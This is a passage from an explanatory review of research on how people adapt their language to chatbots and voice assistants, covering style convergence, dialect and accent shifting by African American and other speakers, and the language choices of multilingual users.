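In all eight languages, ChatGPT converged toward its users more than they converged toward it. Users' average convergence scores for function words ranged from 0.016 in Chinese to 0.052 in Italian, and ChatGPT's score was about two to three times as high as its users' in every language. It is unknown whether Chinese speakers also converge less with one another than speakers of the other languages do.

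English-speaking users differed from the human pattern in one respect, by converging on negative words such as "not", which people in the two human datasets barely did. Blevins suspects this is because ChatGPT mirrors its users. If a user complains that an answer is not right, ChatGPT may send a reply full of "not". If the user then complains again, they appear to be following the chatbot.

Blevins concludes that people accommodate language models no differently than they would another person. That seems to contradict Zhang and Yu, but the measure would miss the change that they found. Suppose a customer writes "please" in 40% of her messages to human agents and 10% of her messages to a chatbot. Right after the other side has used the word, the figures rise to 44% and 14%:

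with human agents: 0.44 − 0.40 = 0.04

with the chatbot: 0.14 − 0.10 = 0.04

She converges equally with people and chatbots, but says "please" to people four times as often. Subtracting her usual rate removes exactly the difference in style that Zhang and Yu measured. An early experiment by the psychologist Susan Brennan, which Branigan and colleagues describe, showed both effects within the same conversation. People typed questions to a partner they believed was either a person or a computer. Their messages to the "computer" were shorter at first, but by the second half, message length depended only on how long the partner's answers were. They still used fewer personal pronouns and acknowledgements with the "computer".

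### How much do users drift over a conversation?

Chen and colleagues found only a slight drift toward the chatbot's pronouns. It involved only "I" and "you" words, with no change in articles, prepositions or other types of function word. Similarity rose in 50.2% of conversations. It grew mainly in miscellaneous conversations, such as brainstorming and role-play, and not at all in conversations about coding.

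Part of the drift may have causes other than the chatbot. As conversations went on, users wrote "I" less and so moved closer to GPT-4o, which seldom uses it. Strangers talking on the telephone also said "I" less over time, but because both callers made the same change, it didn't make them more alike. Overall, the callers' use of function words grew less similar. Chen and colleagues caution against attributing this contrast with chatbot users to AI, because it could equally come from comparing typing with speech.

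Chang and Wang, in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, looked for cultural differences among 1,500 people from 75 countries who talked to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. For each type of word, they calculated how similar the two sides were:

similarity = 1 − |user's share − chatbot's share| ÷ (user's share + chatbot's share)

If pronouns make up 6% of a user's words and 4% of the chatbot's, the similarity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, ignoring a tiny constant they added to avoid dividing by zero. To see which side was following the other, they tested whether one side's use of a word type helped predict the other side's use of it in the next turn.

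Chatbots followed users more often than users followed chatbots, as in Blevins's data. Depending on the group of countries, the chatbot adapted on 47% to 81% of word types and users on 18% to 46%. Users from countries where people are less accepting of hierarchy adapted on 31% of word types, compared with 25% for users from the most hierarchical countries. That difference is small, and the analysis assigns each user the average score of their birth country. The data also include no conversations between people from the same countries, so they can't show whether these users treat chatbots differently from other people.

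Chang and Wang report that users' and chatbots' styles converged over the conversation on 58 of 98 word types. But they counted a word type as converging if its similarity rose faster than the average, and roughly half would usually pass that test even if users and chatbots weren't becoming more alike.

### Where dialect fits in

A person can be curt with a chatbot, repeat its vocabulary and avoid using their own dialect, all in the same conversation. These are separate choices, and scores for politeness or for convergence with the chatbot's language don't measure whether people avoid their dialect.

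The choices can still affect one another. The woman planning her cookout in Atlanta might type "atlanta saturday afternoon chance of rain", which has no verb and so no place to use a habitual *be* or leave off an *-s*. Her message would look the same whether or not she was avoiding African American English. In a long, chatty message, she would have to choose repeatedly. Dialect may therefore be rare in chatbot logs partly because messages are short, not only because people avoid it. Researchers can separate the two causes only by counting the places where a dialect form could have appeared.

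Convergence could also lead people to use their dialect less. A user who picks up wording from a chatbot's standard English replies will move toward standard English, even if she never decides to, unless the chatbot moves toward her dialect first.

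## How do speakers of stigmatised dialects change their speech for voice technology?

Many people speak a little more slowly or loudly to a voice assistant than to another person. Speakers of stigmatised dialects say they do this too, and many say they also change their accent, grammar or vocabulary to sound more standard. Their accounts agree closely, but researchers have rarely checked them against recordings, so it is hard to tell how much of the change is in dialect rather than in speed or volume.

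### What African American users report

Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to record their experiences with voice technology in a diary as they happened over two weeks. Participants also re-enacted a failure on video and tried a set task, such as messaging a relative. When asked, 28 of the 30 said they had changed the way they talk to get different results.

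That figure can't be generalised to all African Americans, because the researchers used a screening survey to select 30 people who had experienced errors and believed their way of speaking was the cause. The question was also broad enough that someone who had once repeated a street name more slowly could answer yes. Some participants described a change of dialect. One said he talks "real clear" and leaves out his usual slang, and a young woman from Texas noticed that she got different results when she dropped her dialect. But the 28 disagreed about why they had to change. Fifteen agreed that the technology doesn't understand people from their racial group, while nine disagreed, eight of them strongly.

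In *It's Kind of Like Code-Switching*, Harrington, Garg and colleagues (2022) observed 30 Black older adults from low-income neighbourhoods in Chicago and Detroit using a Google Home. About half had never used a voice assistant. Participants first kept a diary of health questions and discussed them in interviews, then asked the device about topics such as blood pressure and medication.

Several participants said they had to speak standard English to the device. One woman's rule was "no ebonic". Others said they avoided "gonna", "wanna" and "fixin" (as in "fixin to", meaning "about to"), or spoke with less inflection. Some did this from their first question because they assumed the device would need it, as audience design predicts. They were also used to changing their speech, and one participant compared it to the code-switching that "we do all the time", depending on who is listening.

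However, much of the trouble Harrington and colleagues saw had little to do with dialect. All but two participants struggled with the phrase that wakes the device, saying "Hi Google" or just "Google" instead of "Hey Google". The device also interrupted people. When one participant mentioned being a borderline diabetic and asked for information on prevention, it began answering before the word "prevention" and talked about glucose intolerance in general. Harrington and colleagues argue that cultural background explains more of the breakdowns than age or inexperience does. But they had no white older adults for comparison, and new users of any background can forget to say "Hey".

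The 19 AAE speakers whom Cunningham and colleagues interviewed in 2021 described similar changes. One said you have to make your voice "more white sounding". Another felt they had to "change me to interface with this technology" and that it wasn't worth the effort. Cunningham and colleagues call this unrecorded effort invisible labour.

### A larger survey, and other accents

The largest and most recent of these studies, *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), surveyed or interviewed 215 people between 2023 and 2025. The Atlanta group was mainly African American, and the Gulf Coast group included African Americans and speakers of French Creole. Most participants in Miami Beach had Caribbean or Hispanic backgrounds, and most in Tucson were Native American. The table shows the percentage of participants in each place who said they respond to recognition failures in a given way.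 A dash means the questionnaire there did not offer that answer.

| Response | Atlanta | Gulf Coast | Miami Beach | Tucson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | 87 | 75 | 84 | 84 |
| Change speech or code-switch | 58 | – | – | – |
| Change words or phrases | – | 54 | 60 | 72 |
| Slow down | – | 69 | 72 | 76 |
| Speak louder | – | 59 | 84 | 88 |
| Enunciate more | – | 48 | 84 | 84 |
| Imitate the assistant | 16 | 26 | 47 | 28 |
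| Ask another person | 10 | 21 | 37 | 36 |
| Stop using the technology | 48 | 36 | 56 | 80 |

The percentages are high everywhere, but the differences between places are hard to interpret because the groups differ in more than dialect. Liang and Wassink recruited at a conference of Black engineers in Atlanta, on a university campus in Miami and through Native American centres in Tucson, where only 25 people took part.

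Imitating the assistant is the answer closest to convergence, and it was most common in Miami Beach. One participant there reported placing calls in a "non-Miami accent", which they called the way "normal people talk". Another, of Guyanese heritage, wanted a Caribbean Alexa that would understand Caribbean Creole. A participant on the Gulf Coast described putting on a "white voice" to get an immediate response from Siri.

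In Mother Jones' *Hey Siri—Why Don’t You Understand More People Like Me?*, a writer who speaks Indian English describes asking a Google Home for Bollywood songs every evening with their three-year-old daughter. After several days, both were pronouncing the Hindi titles with an American accent. When the writer switched the device to its Indian English voice, it understood them no better, but the daughter stopped changing her accent in English. This is one family's experience, but it suggests that an assistant's accent can prompt people to change theirs, whether they are imitating it or guessing what it will understand.

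Halcyon Lawrence, a Trinidadian scholar of voice technology, told the magazine that she must code-switch to use it, and compared this to how colonial rulers disciplined people's language. Keele University's *Tech companies must ensure that AI assistants can understand more accents* gives similar but less detailed evidence from India. It reports on interviews with users there, some of them frustrated at being misunderstood, and concludes that people interact differently with assistants depending on their accent.

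The best-known British figure comes from a survey of visitors to a robot exhibition at the Life Science Centre in Newcastle. In *Voice-activated AI makes local speech patterns even more important*, the linguist Erin Carrie reports that 79% of visitors with regional accents said they altered their speech so that voice assistants would understand them. The Week's *Why smart speakers pose a threat to regional accents* puts the number surveyed at 444 and, citing the Daily Telegraph, describes people with strong accents as "reverting to received pronunciation", the prestige accent of England. This is a much stronger claim than Carrie's, because people who only spoke louder or more slowly would also have altered their speech.

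The University of Sheffield's *Ey up, AI! Landmark study helps AI better understand accents and dialects* cites another British survey, in which 52% of UK residents, and 71% of those in Scotland, were concerned that AI might struggle to understand them. This concern may or may not lead people to change how they speak.

For *It's not a representation of me*, Michel, Kaur and colleagues (2025) interviewed people with various accents about synthetic voice services. Many said they code-switch to fit in or be understood, but ten resisted changing their accents. The interviewees were describing their lives in general, so some of the ten may still speak carefully to voice assistants such as Siri.

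### Is it their dialect that changes?

Slowing down, speaking louder and enunciating are not changes of dialect. Californian students also slowed down for Alexa, and German speakers spoke louder. Avoiding "gonna" is ambiguous because speakers of every American dialect say it, and many avoid it when they want to sound formal. Changing "she working" to "she is working" would be clearer evidence of a change of dialect, as would a shift in the pronunciation of particular vowels or consonants.

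None of the surveys separates changes in dialect from other changes in speech. In Atlanta, Liang and Wassink offered respondents a single answer that covered both code-switching and any other change in speech. Elsewhere they listed specific changes, but none that named dialect. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own study and ask future researchers to find out whether people who adapt their speech are changing features of their dialect.

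Cohn and Mengesha recorded AAE speakers. According to AIP Publishing's *Machine Listening* (2024), the participants were 19 adults who identified as Black or African American and had had problems with voice technology. At home, they made everyday requests, such as asking for a weather forecast, while imagining that they were speaking to a voice assistant, then a friend or relative, then a stranger. This gave 153 recordings, 51 for each imagined listener, so each participant made fewer than three per listener on average.

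Participants spoke more slowly and with less variation in pitch to the imagined assistant than to either person. One of the two people was a stranger, which helps rule out the explanation that participants were only being cautious, as many dialect speakers are with people they don't know.

Because the participants spoke to imagined listeners, nobody misheard them. They can't have been reacting to errors, which leaves expectation or habit as the explanation. But people acting out a conversation may perform their idea of how one talks to Siri, and exaggerate it. In the Across Acoustics podcast interview *Why don't speech recognition systems understand African American English?*, Cohn says the next step is to study real interactions.

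Some of the change in pace and pitch may also have come from the wording of the requests, if the recordings differed as Cohn's examples do. The example of a request to the assistant is "Assistant, get weather in LA on Thursday", and the one for a relative is "Hey, Dad, what's the weather gonna be like in LA on Tuesday?" People tend to run the words of the second sentence together, and a question usually has a different intonation from a command.

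Participants who reported more recognition errors didn't adjust their speech more than those who reported fewer. But most participants said voice technology misunderstood them most or all of the time, so the study had too few people who were usually understood to have much chance of detecting a difference. It also can't show how speakers of African American English (AAE) would talk if machines had always understood them.

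The flatter pitch has at least three possible explanations. Cohn suggests that speakers are imitating the monotone they associate with synthetic voices. It may also be part of the style that many people use with machines, although the low-error Siri experiment fits this better than the Alexa experiment by Cohn and Zellou, where pitch varied more. Finally, speakers may be moving away from AAE. The linguist Nicole Holliday found that the intonation of 29 AAE-speaking students depended on whom they were talking to, and Harrington and colleagues' participants counted speaking with less inflection as part of code-switching. Pace and pitch alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and Cohn and Mengesha have not yet reported on features specific to AAE.

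### Do they change more than other people do?

None of these studies measures whether AAE speakers change their speech for machines more than speakers of the standard variety do. Cohn and Mengesha recorded only AAE speakers, and their results can't be compared directly with those from California, where participants read fixed sentences to a real device.

To measure the difference, researchers would need both groups to do the same task with the same listeners. For pace, the calculation is then simple:

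extra slowing = AAE speakers' slowing for the machine − standard speakers' slowing for the machine

If AAE speakers took 16% longer to say a sentence to Alexa than to a person, and speakers of standard English took 10% longer, both groups would share a 10% slowdown and AAE speakers would slow down by a further 6 percentage points.

Standard speakers have no African American English (AAE) forms to give up, so changes in dialect features have to be measured by comparing how the same person talks to different listeners. Suppose a woman uses an AAE form in 60% of the places where it could occur when she talks to her sister, 25% when she talks to a stranger and 10% when she talks to Alexa. Her use drops by 50 percentage points between her sister and Alexa, but 35 of those points also disappear when she talks to a stranger, so only 15 are specific to the machine. The full drop still matters for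 fairness, because she can't talk to the device the way she talks at home. Separating the two parts helps explain why she changes her speech and predict whether a better recogniser would be enough for her to stop.

### The practical costs

Adapting takes time and attention. Liang and Wassink cite research suggesting that people who keep two dialects for different settings must suppress one to use the other, which takes mental effort. A participant in Tucson said that voice technology made them think about how to talk far more than they did in everyday life. One of Harrington and colleagues' participants would have needed to write questions down before asking them. Another wanted an answer straight away and said that having to work out how to ask was "defeating my purpose".

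Changing dialect doesn't solve every problem. Names often have no standard equivalent. One of Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees has a friend, Jhamal, whose name Siri gets wrong, and a Gulf Coast participant said that Siri calls the wrong person when asked for friends whose names have Black cultural roots. Another of Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees, who does research with Black patients, spends extra time correcting automatic transcripts of their interviews. Asking the patients to change their speech for the software would defeat the point of the interview, because they are talking to the researcher.

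Others avoid speaking to the device or change what they ask. Cunningham and colleagues' interviewees typed their messages or asked relatives to speak for them. Some of Harrington and colleagues' participants gave up on a question after the Google Home failed to understand it, and asked about something else. This matters more than it would for a song request, because they were trying to learn about diabetes or the drugs they were taking.

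About half of Liang and Wassink's participants (49.8%) said they stop using the technology when it fails, which Liang and Wassink interpret as giving up on speech recognition completely. But everyone in the study also reported using voice technology regularly, so many may have meant that they stop for the moment, or that they gave up one device and kept another. The figure is better evidence that people often lose the benefit of speaking to a device than that half of them have stopped for good.

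### The psychological costs

Mengesha and colleagues asked their diarists how they felt when errors occurred and, separately, how they felt about having to change their speech. The table shows how many of the 30 reported each emotion. A dash means no figure was published.

| Emotion | After an error | When changing their speech |
|---|---|---|
| Frustrated | 23 | 16 |
| Bothered | 17 | 20 |
| Disappointed | 16 | 12 |
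| Angry | 15 | 10 |
| Anxious | 10 | – |
| Self-conscious | – | 5 |

These users were clearly unhappy about changing their speech, even if it got them a better result. One participant said that the technology isn't inclusive when she has to change "how I speak and who I am" to use it. In a later study, *Designing for Harm Reduction*, Wenzel and Kaufman (2024) asked 16 multicultural users who had had bad experiences with voice assistants to draw their assistant as a person. One woman drew red sparks bursting out of hers to represent the harm it had done her.

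Some users blame themselves when voice technology fails. A Navajo speaker in Tucson told Liang and Wassink about always thinking first "what am I doing wrong", despite knowing that the fault lies elsewhere. An Atlanta participant wrote of feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language". Self-blame was strongest on the Gulf Coast, where participants were also the most likely to accept the failures and keep using the technology. By contrast, most participants in Mengesha and colleagues' diary study blamed the technology, and only five blamed the way they had spoken.

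Mengesha and colleagues point out that people also report frustration, anger and anxiety after discrimination. But anyone may feel frustrated when a device fails, so a comparison group is essential. *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (Wenzel, Devireddy and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that compared 54 Black and 54 white participants, all frequent users of voice technology.

Each participant made 14 requests over Zoom to what they thought was a new voice assistant. In fact, the researchers chose its replies, which a synthetic woman's voice read out in a white American accent. The assistant failed on five requests for a randomly chosen half of the participants, and on one for the rest. In the error-prone version, for example, it played Adele's "Hello" instead of Lionel Richie's and set a timer for 13 seconds instead of 30.

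Black participants who had the error-prone assistant felt more self-conscious afterwards than those who had the accurate one. They also reported less positive emotion and lower self-esteem, and scored lower on a measure of how people value the social groups they belong to. The errors had little effect on white participants apart from a smaller drop in self-esteem.

Opinions of the assistant followed a similar pattern. Black participants gave the accurate version an average rating of 5.30 and the error-prone one 4.46. White participants' averages were 4.77 and 5.06, a difference that could be due to chance. The two groups differed both because Black participants liked the accurate assistant more than white participants did and because they liked the error-prone one less.

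Both groups encountered the same errors, so the errors must have meant different things to them. Wenzel and colleagues compare the errors to microaggressions, the small everyday slights that remind people of prejudice against their group. People who have often had to repeat themselves because of how they talk can hear "I didn't understand what you said" as a judgement on their speech, even from a machine.

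The experiment is good evidence that recognition errors can hurt some users more than others, but it doesn't reproduce daily life. Wenzel and colleagues based the higher error rate on the share of Black speakers' words that recognisers get wrong, which differs from the share of requests that fail. They measured feelings only once, straight after the session, and selected participants by race without asking what dialect they spoke.

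Wenzel and colleagues did not record whether anyone changed their speech, so their results show the effect of being misheard but not of adapting. Someone who switches to standard English may avoid some errors and the bad feelings that follow, but then has to keep monitoring how they talk. The study leaves open whether code-switching reduces the harm or adds to it.

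## Do dialect speakers use their dialect when they type to chatbots?

Many African Americans say they drop their dialect when they talk to voice assistants. Researchers know much less about what dialect speakers do when they type to a chatbot. Features of African American English (AAE) rarely appear in chatbot logs, as we would expect if people were avoiding them. But nobody knows how many AAE speakers wrote the messages in those logs, and people have reasons for writing standard English that are unrelated to chatbots.

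### Counting dialect in chat logs

Kou and colleagues counted dialect features in WildChat, the collection of shared ChatGPT conversations that Blevins also used. They analyzed the first message of each English conversation if it was 20 to 300 words long, which gave them 162,842 messages. Their software flagged AAE grammar in 0.50% of these, or about 814.

Most of the flags were wrong. A panel of at least five people with PhD-level training looked at 13 of the flagged messages without knowing what the software had decided, and found real AAE features in only three. Both messages flagged for "ain't" were correct, but only one of the 11 flagged for multiple negation (as in "I don't know nothing") was. The false alarms came mostly from code, names and templates for creative writing. Kou and colleagues scaled down the count accordingly:

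0.50% × 3/13 ≈ 0.12%

That is about 190 messages. Thirteen is a small sample, so the share of correct flags could plausibly be from 8% to 50%, and the true figure from 0.04% to 0.25%.

The software had seemed reliable on tidier text, where it flagged only 0.03% of a set of ordinary written instructions. But when dialect is rare, even a small error rate can make most of the flags false. Suppose one of 1,000 messages contains real dialect, and a program flags that message and four others. It classifies 99.6% of the messages correctly, but four of its five flags are false.

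The software also flagged Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore, in 0.04% of messages. The panel checked five of those messages and rejected the label for all five, but five is too few to show that the logs contain no Singlish.

The corrected figure of 0.12% probably understates how much AAE the logs contain. The count relied on a few features such as "ain't", "y'all", "finna" (about to) and multiple negation. Kou and colleagues left out two of the most common features, the missing *-s* in "who keep" and the missing *is* in "she working", because their software couldn't detect them reliably. Their example message about theater tickets includes "who keep dragging me", but it would have been counted only because it also contains "y'all".

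The panel's check also did not show how many AAE messages the software missed, because it included only two unflagged messages. Neither contained AAE, but if 1% of unflagged messages did, two chosen at random would both lack it 98% of the time. That 1% would be about 1,600 messages, more than eight times the corrected count.

Kou and colleagues may also have removed some AAE when they excluded messages marked as toxic. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which toxicity detectors flagged AAE more often than equivalent standard English. But some of the confirmed messages may not come from AAE speakers, because "ain't", "y'all" and multiple negation are also on Kou and colleagues' list of features for Appalachian English.

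### Why a low count doesn't prove that people adapt

Even if 0.12% were exactly right, it would be low only in comparison with what we should expect from people who don't adapt. That depends on two numbers:

expected share = share of messages written by AAE speakers × share of their everyday messages that contain a counted feature

Here are two invented cases:

5% × 10% = 0.5%

1% × 12% = 0.12%

In the first case, AAE speakers would be using these features with ChatGPT about a quarter as often as they do elsewhere, which would be strong evidence that something suppresses the features. In the second, they would be using them as often with ChatGPT as elsewhere. Without the correction for false alarms, anyone who accepted the first pair of numbers would have compared them with a count of 0.50% and concluded that nobody adapts.

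Both cases are plausible. About one in seven Americans is Black, and not all Black Americans speak AAE. People in many other countries also write to ChatGPT in English, so AAE speakers could easily send closer to 1% of the messages than 5%.

To decide between the two cases, researchers would need to know which messages AAE speakers wrote and how often these speakers use the same features when writing to friends, relatives and colleagues. WildChat doesn't include this information. Existing collections of AAE tweets can't provide it either, because the people who wrote them may not use chatbots and because researchers often choose tweets because they contain dialect. For example, each of the 225 tweets that Kou and colleagues used in another part of their study had to contain at least one of the counted features.

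### Social class and prompting

*The AI Gap* (Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2025) connects real prompts to the social class of the people who wrote them, but it did not record their dialect. The researchers surveyed 1,000 native English speakers, nearly all in Britain and the United States, through a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants placed themselves on a social ladder from 1 to 10, which the researchers divided into lower (1–3), middle (4–7) and upper class (8–10). They also supplied 6,482 recent requests they had made to chatbots.

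| | Lower | Middle | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per prompt | 27.0 | 22.3 | 18.4 |
| Concreteness of words (1 = abstract, 5 = concrete) | 2.66 | 2.63 | 2.57 |
| Prompts with a greeting, thanks or similar | 6.3% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompts with jargon | 3.3% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| Prompts with a verb | 63.0% | 65.0% | 63.4% |

Lower-class participants wrote longer prompts than upper-class participants, who used slightly more abstract words than everyone else. Both differences were statistically significant. The paper's abstract also says that lower-class participants were more likely to write "hello" and "thank you", but that difference could be due to chance.

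Bassignana and colleagues suggest that upper-class users need fewer words because they have larger vocabularies. Their data don't support this. They found no significant class difference in the variety of words used, though they think prompts may be too narrow to reveal one. The average word counts could also depend on a few participants who pasted in long texts.

The difference in concreteness may come from what people asked about. In questions about money, lower-class participants wanted to reduce their debts, while upper-class participants wanted to know how long to invest. Questions about inclusivity or workplace communication, which are full of abstract words, came mainly from the upper class. A simple program that guessed a writer's class from the words in a prompt scored 39 out of 100, compared with 25 for always guessing the most common class. It may have relied on these topics as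 much as on writing style.

None of this shows whether people dropped their dialect, but *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?* (2026) offers a hint. It found that lower-class communities on social media used more words that appeared only once. The paper speculates that these include slang and non-standard expressions. If so, the lack of any class difference in the vocabulary of prompts could mean that people leave out their slang when they write to a chatbot. But the two studies looked at different people writing about different things, and a request for a recipe leaves less room for slang than a conversation on social media.

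Another difficulty is that the software found no verb in more than a third of prompts (last row of the table). Like the Atlanta woman's weather query, these prompts left almost no room for AAE grammar. One upper-class participant asked, "What wine with red tuna belly". People of every class use this clipped style with search engines, but a program that checks for a missing *is* might flag it as dialect.

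### What AAE speakers say about typing

Basoah and colleagues come closer to comparing how the same people write to friends and to chatbots. They interviewed 13 Black Americans about writing tools such as autocorrect, Grammarly and ChatGPT, and watched them use some of the tools. Ten of the 13 had a bachelor's degree or higher, so they may have had more practice than most people at writing standard English.

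Many of them said they regularly use AAE in text messages. One graduate student said, "I'm not going to text my friends in like a formal way". So AAE speakers in the logs who write standard English to ChatGPT aren't writing as they always do.

The only direct statement about typing AAE to a chatbot is second-hand. One participant described a colleague who texts in AAE but doesn't feel comfortable using it with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT doesn't always recognize it. People give the same reason for changing how they talk to voice assistants. This account suggests that at least one person probably avoids AAE when typing to a chatbot, but it doesn't show how common that is.

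Basoah and colleagues also had participants spend three minutes writing some gossip to an imaginary best friend. They asked for natural language, including slang, and told participants not to correct their mistakes. An interviewer then pasted each text into ChatGPT and asked it to continue the story in the same voice. Because the interviewer wrote the request, the study doesn't show how participants would have written to ChatGPT themselves. If participants had also typed their own request about the same gossip, the researchers could have directly compared how they wrote to a friend and to ChatGPT.

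The one text they print in full shows how counting dialect features can mislead. The participant wrote about a "lil rapper" who had died "or sum like that", and thought the family was being "a lil sus" (suspicious). The text is full of slang but has no "ain't", "y'all", "finna" or multiple negation. ChatGPT's continuation used "ain't" three times. Software like Kou and colleagues' would probably have missed the participant's writing and flagged ChatGPT's imitation of it.

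### Other reasons to write in the standard variety

People may use the standard variety with a chatbot because they use it for most of their writing. In Switzerland, for example, people write mostly in Standard German but usually speak Swiss German dialects in everyday life, according to SocietyByte's *Dialect Bias in AI* (2026). A Swiss user who types in Standard German may therefore be following a habit she learned at school.

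German-dialect speakers elsewhere may have similar habits. In *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (2024), a survey about language technology, some respondents commented that they find it easier to write in Standard German than in dialect. Others wanted to search with dialect words that have no direct Standard German equivalent, which gives them a reason to type some dialect. More respondents saw a use for voice assistants that understand dialect (71%) than for chatbots that do (52%), which suggests that many think of their dialect mainly as something they speak.

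This explanation is weaker for AAE, since Basoah and colleagues' participants do write it. But they write it to friends, and a message to a chatbot may feel more like an email or a web search. If a woman texts her sister in AAE but uses standard English with her bank and Google as well as ChatGPT, her switch isn't specific to chatbots.

The task could also affect whether people use dialect. People often ask chatbots for help with cover letters and work emails, and may slip into the style of the document they want. For *Amplify Initiative* (2025), experts in five African countries wrote queries for an AI dataset, and those in English were mostly about formal subjects such as health, education and law. This is weak evidence about everyday use, because the project commissioned the queries from specialists. People can also make informal requests for formal tasks. Someone can ask "y'all got any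 tips for a cover letter?" and still get a conventional letter. If the task were the main reason people avoid dialect, dialect should be much more common in messages about films, food or relationships than in messages about work.

*DialectLLM* (2026) offers a little evidence that people feel dialect can belong in a conversation with a machine. Native speakers of six varieties of English, including Indian, Irish and Nigerian English, judged computer-generated replies in their own variety. Their comments suggest that some dialect features that seemed wrong for a chatbot would have been natural from a user. But people who find dialect natural from a user may still not type it themselves, especially if they expect the chatbot to misunderstand.

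Autocorrect can remove dialect even when people don't mean to avoid it. Basoah and colleagues' participants complained that it changes their slang, sometimes so much that a message makes no sense. One expected that if she typed "fleek" (as in "on fleek", meaning perfect), the software would suggest "flake". The graduate student restores her slang when she texts friends because she cares how she sounds to them. She would have less reason to do this with a chatbot that understands the corrected word. Her messages to ChatGPT could then contain less dialect than her messages to friends, even though she typed both the same way. Autocorrect probably explains missing slang better than missing grammar, since a phrase like "she working" contains no misspelled words to correct.

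Finally, the people in a chat log may not be typical of a dialect's speakers. Bassignana and colleagues found that people who placed themselves lower on the social ladder used chatbots less often, so counting messages in a log gives them less weight. WildChat also includes only people who agreed to share their conversations. Above all, a log can't include people who tried a chatbot, found that it didn't understand them and stopped using it. If the people most attached to writing in dialect are the most likely to leave, dialect will become rarer in the logs even if no one changes how they write.

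## Which language do multilingual people use with AI systems?

Many multilingual people use English with AI systems even when they speak another language at home, but the share who do so varies widely by language. In *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people ask chatbots whether they are human, most participants whose main language was Hindi reported using AI in English, while Spanish speakers used Spanish. In an Italian survey, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 95% of respondents used Italian with chatbots and 52% used English, so roughly half used both. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that 39% of the conversations it analysed were in languages other than English, including Persian, Chinese and Yoruba, even though the country is mostly English-speaking.

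### Four languages and one chatbot

In Curaçao and Aruba, many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local Creole in daily life. The Creole is spelled Papiamentu in Curaçao and Papiamento in Aruba, and researchers often write Papiamentu/o for both. It is the main home language of 79% of people in Curaçao, compared with 4% for English.

Bush, Minnaar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bilingual*, asked 42 university students on the two islands to type to a chatbot for five minutes about their studies and careers, then for five minutes about local food and traditions. The chatbot ran on GPT-5.5 or Llama 4 Maverick. It opened each conversation in English, but the students knew they could answer in any language. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to reply in the language of the student's latest message.

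Students wrote mostly in English in both conversations. Papiamentu/o and Spanish together made up 15% of the average student's messages about university and 24% of those about food. Students switched languages between messages but hardly ever within one.

In a survey afterwards, most students named Papiamentu/o as their main language with family (74%) and friends (83%), and 60% named Dutch for university. Two-thirds named English for AI, although it didn't lead in any of the other settings. So they weren't simply treating the chatbot as another formal setting, which would have favoured Dutch.

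The evidence that the topic changed their language is weaker. The rise from 15% to 24% could be due to chance, and nearly all of it came from the 18 students who used GPT-5.5:

| Messages in Papiamentu/o or Spanish | University | Food and traditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (18 students) | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (24 students) | 23.9% | 24.5% |
| All 42 students | 14.9% | 23.6% |

The increase in the GPT-5.5 group was statistically significant, but Bush and colleagues had not planned to analyse the models separately. They also did not assign the models at random. Each student got whichever model was available that day, so the two groups may have differed before they used the models.

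The food conversation always came second, so students may have used more Papiamentu/o in it because they had already seen the chatbot follow their choice of language. The chatbot also asked them to name a popular local food, and the instructions for labelling each message's language had no rule for answers that were only the name of a dish. If an answer like "pastechi" was labelled as Papiamentu/o, some of the rise came from the question.

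Twenty international medical students in Curaçao, who study entirely in English, followed the same procedure. Their share of English fell from 99% to 87% when the topic changed to food, and the languages that replaced it included Urdu, Punjabi and Spanish. This makes chance a less likely explanation, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations because the order and the questions were the same.

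The English greeting probably raised the amount of English in both conversations. Students sent only five to seven messages per conversation, so a single English reply to the greeting made up a large share of them. The chatbot then replied in English, which gave students a reason to continue in English. Bush and colleagues say the most important follow-up is to vary the opening language. Only 42 of the 64 students who began the study finished it.

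Students didn't report feeling less comfortable switching languages with a chatbot than with a person, but their answers were too inconsistent to show much. The survey asked whether they were more comfortable switching with a chatbot than with a person, and separately asked the reverse. Anyone who agreed with one should have disagreed with the other, yet the answers were almost unrelated. International students who agreed with one tended to agree with the other.

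### Do people follow the machine's language?

People change their language to match a chatbot's, sometimes by a lot. Parekh, Ahn and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Linguistic Accommodation in Code-Switched Human-Machine Dialogues*, had 164 people who knew Hindi and English play a game with a program. The person and the program each had a list of friends and chatted to find the one friend on both lists. The program used only English in some games, only Hindi in others, and various mixtures of the two in the rest.

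| Program's language | User's messages in English | In Hindi | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| Hindi only | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| Random mixture | 12% | 41% | 46% |

Even when people wrote to a program that used only English, 43% of their messages contained Hindi. That is far more mixing than in Curaçao and Aruba, but the game encouraged it. Players had to pass a test of Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, and the instructions were in Hinglish.

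Many people also like a chatbot that mixes languages. For *Do Multilingual Users Prefer Chat-bots that Code-mix?* (2020), Bawa, Khadpe and colleagues had 91 people in India chat with an English-only chatbot and then with one that mixed Hindi and English. Because software couldn't yet mix languages well, trained linguists secretly rewrote an ordinary English chatbot's replies, changing "Glad to hear it" to "Sunkar acha laga", for example.

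On a seven-point scale, participants rated the language-mixing chatbot's conversation at 5.28 on average and the English-only chatbot's at 4.46. They rated how human the chatbots seemed at 5.24 and 4.39, respectively. When asked to explain, 53% of participants gave the mixing as a reason for a better rating and 13% as a reason for a worse one, complaining of awkward sentences or too much mixing. But everyone used the English-only chatbot first, so some of the difference could be due to novelty or practice.

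For half of the participants, the second chatbot mixed languages in every reply. For the others, it began in English, added a little Hindi and returned to English if the user didn't mix languages too. Of the 91 participants, 64 mixed languages themselves. Among these 64, the version that began in English scored slightly lower for seeming human (5.38 against 5.50), though opinions of it varied a little less.

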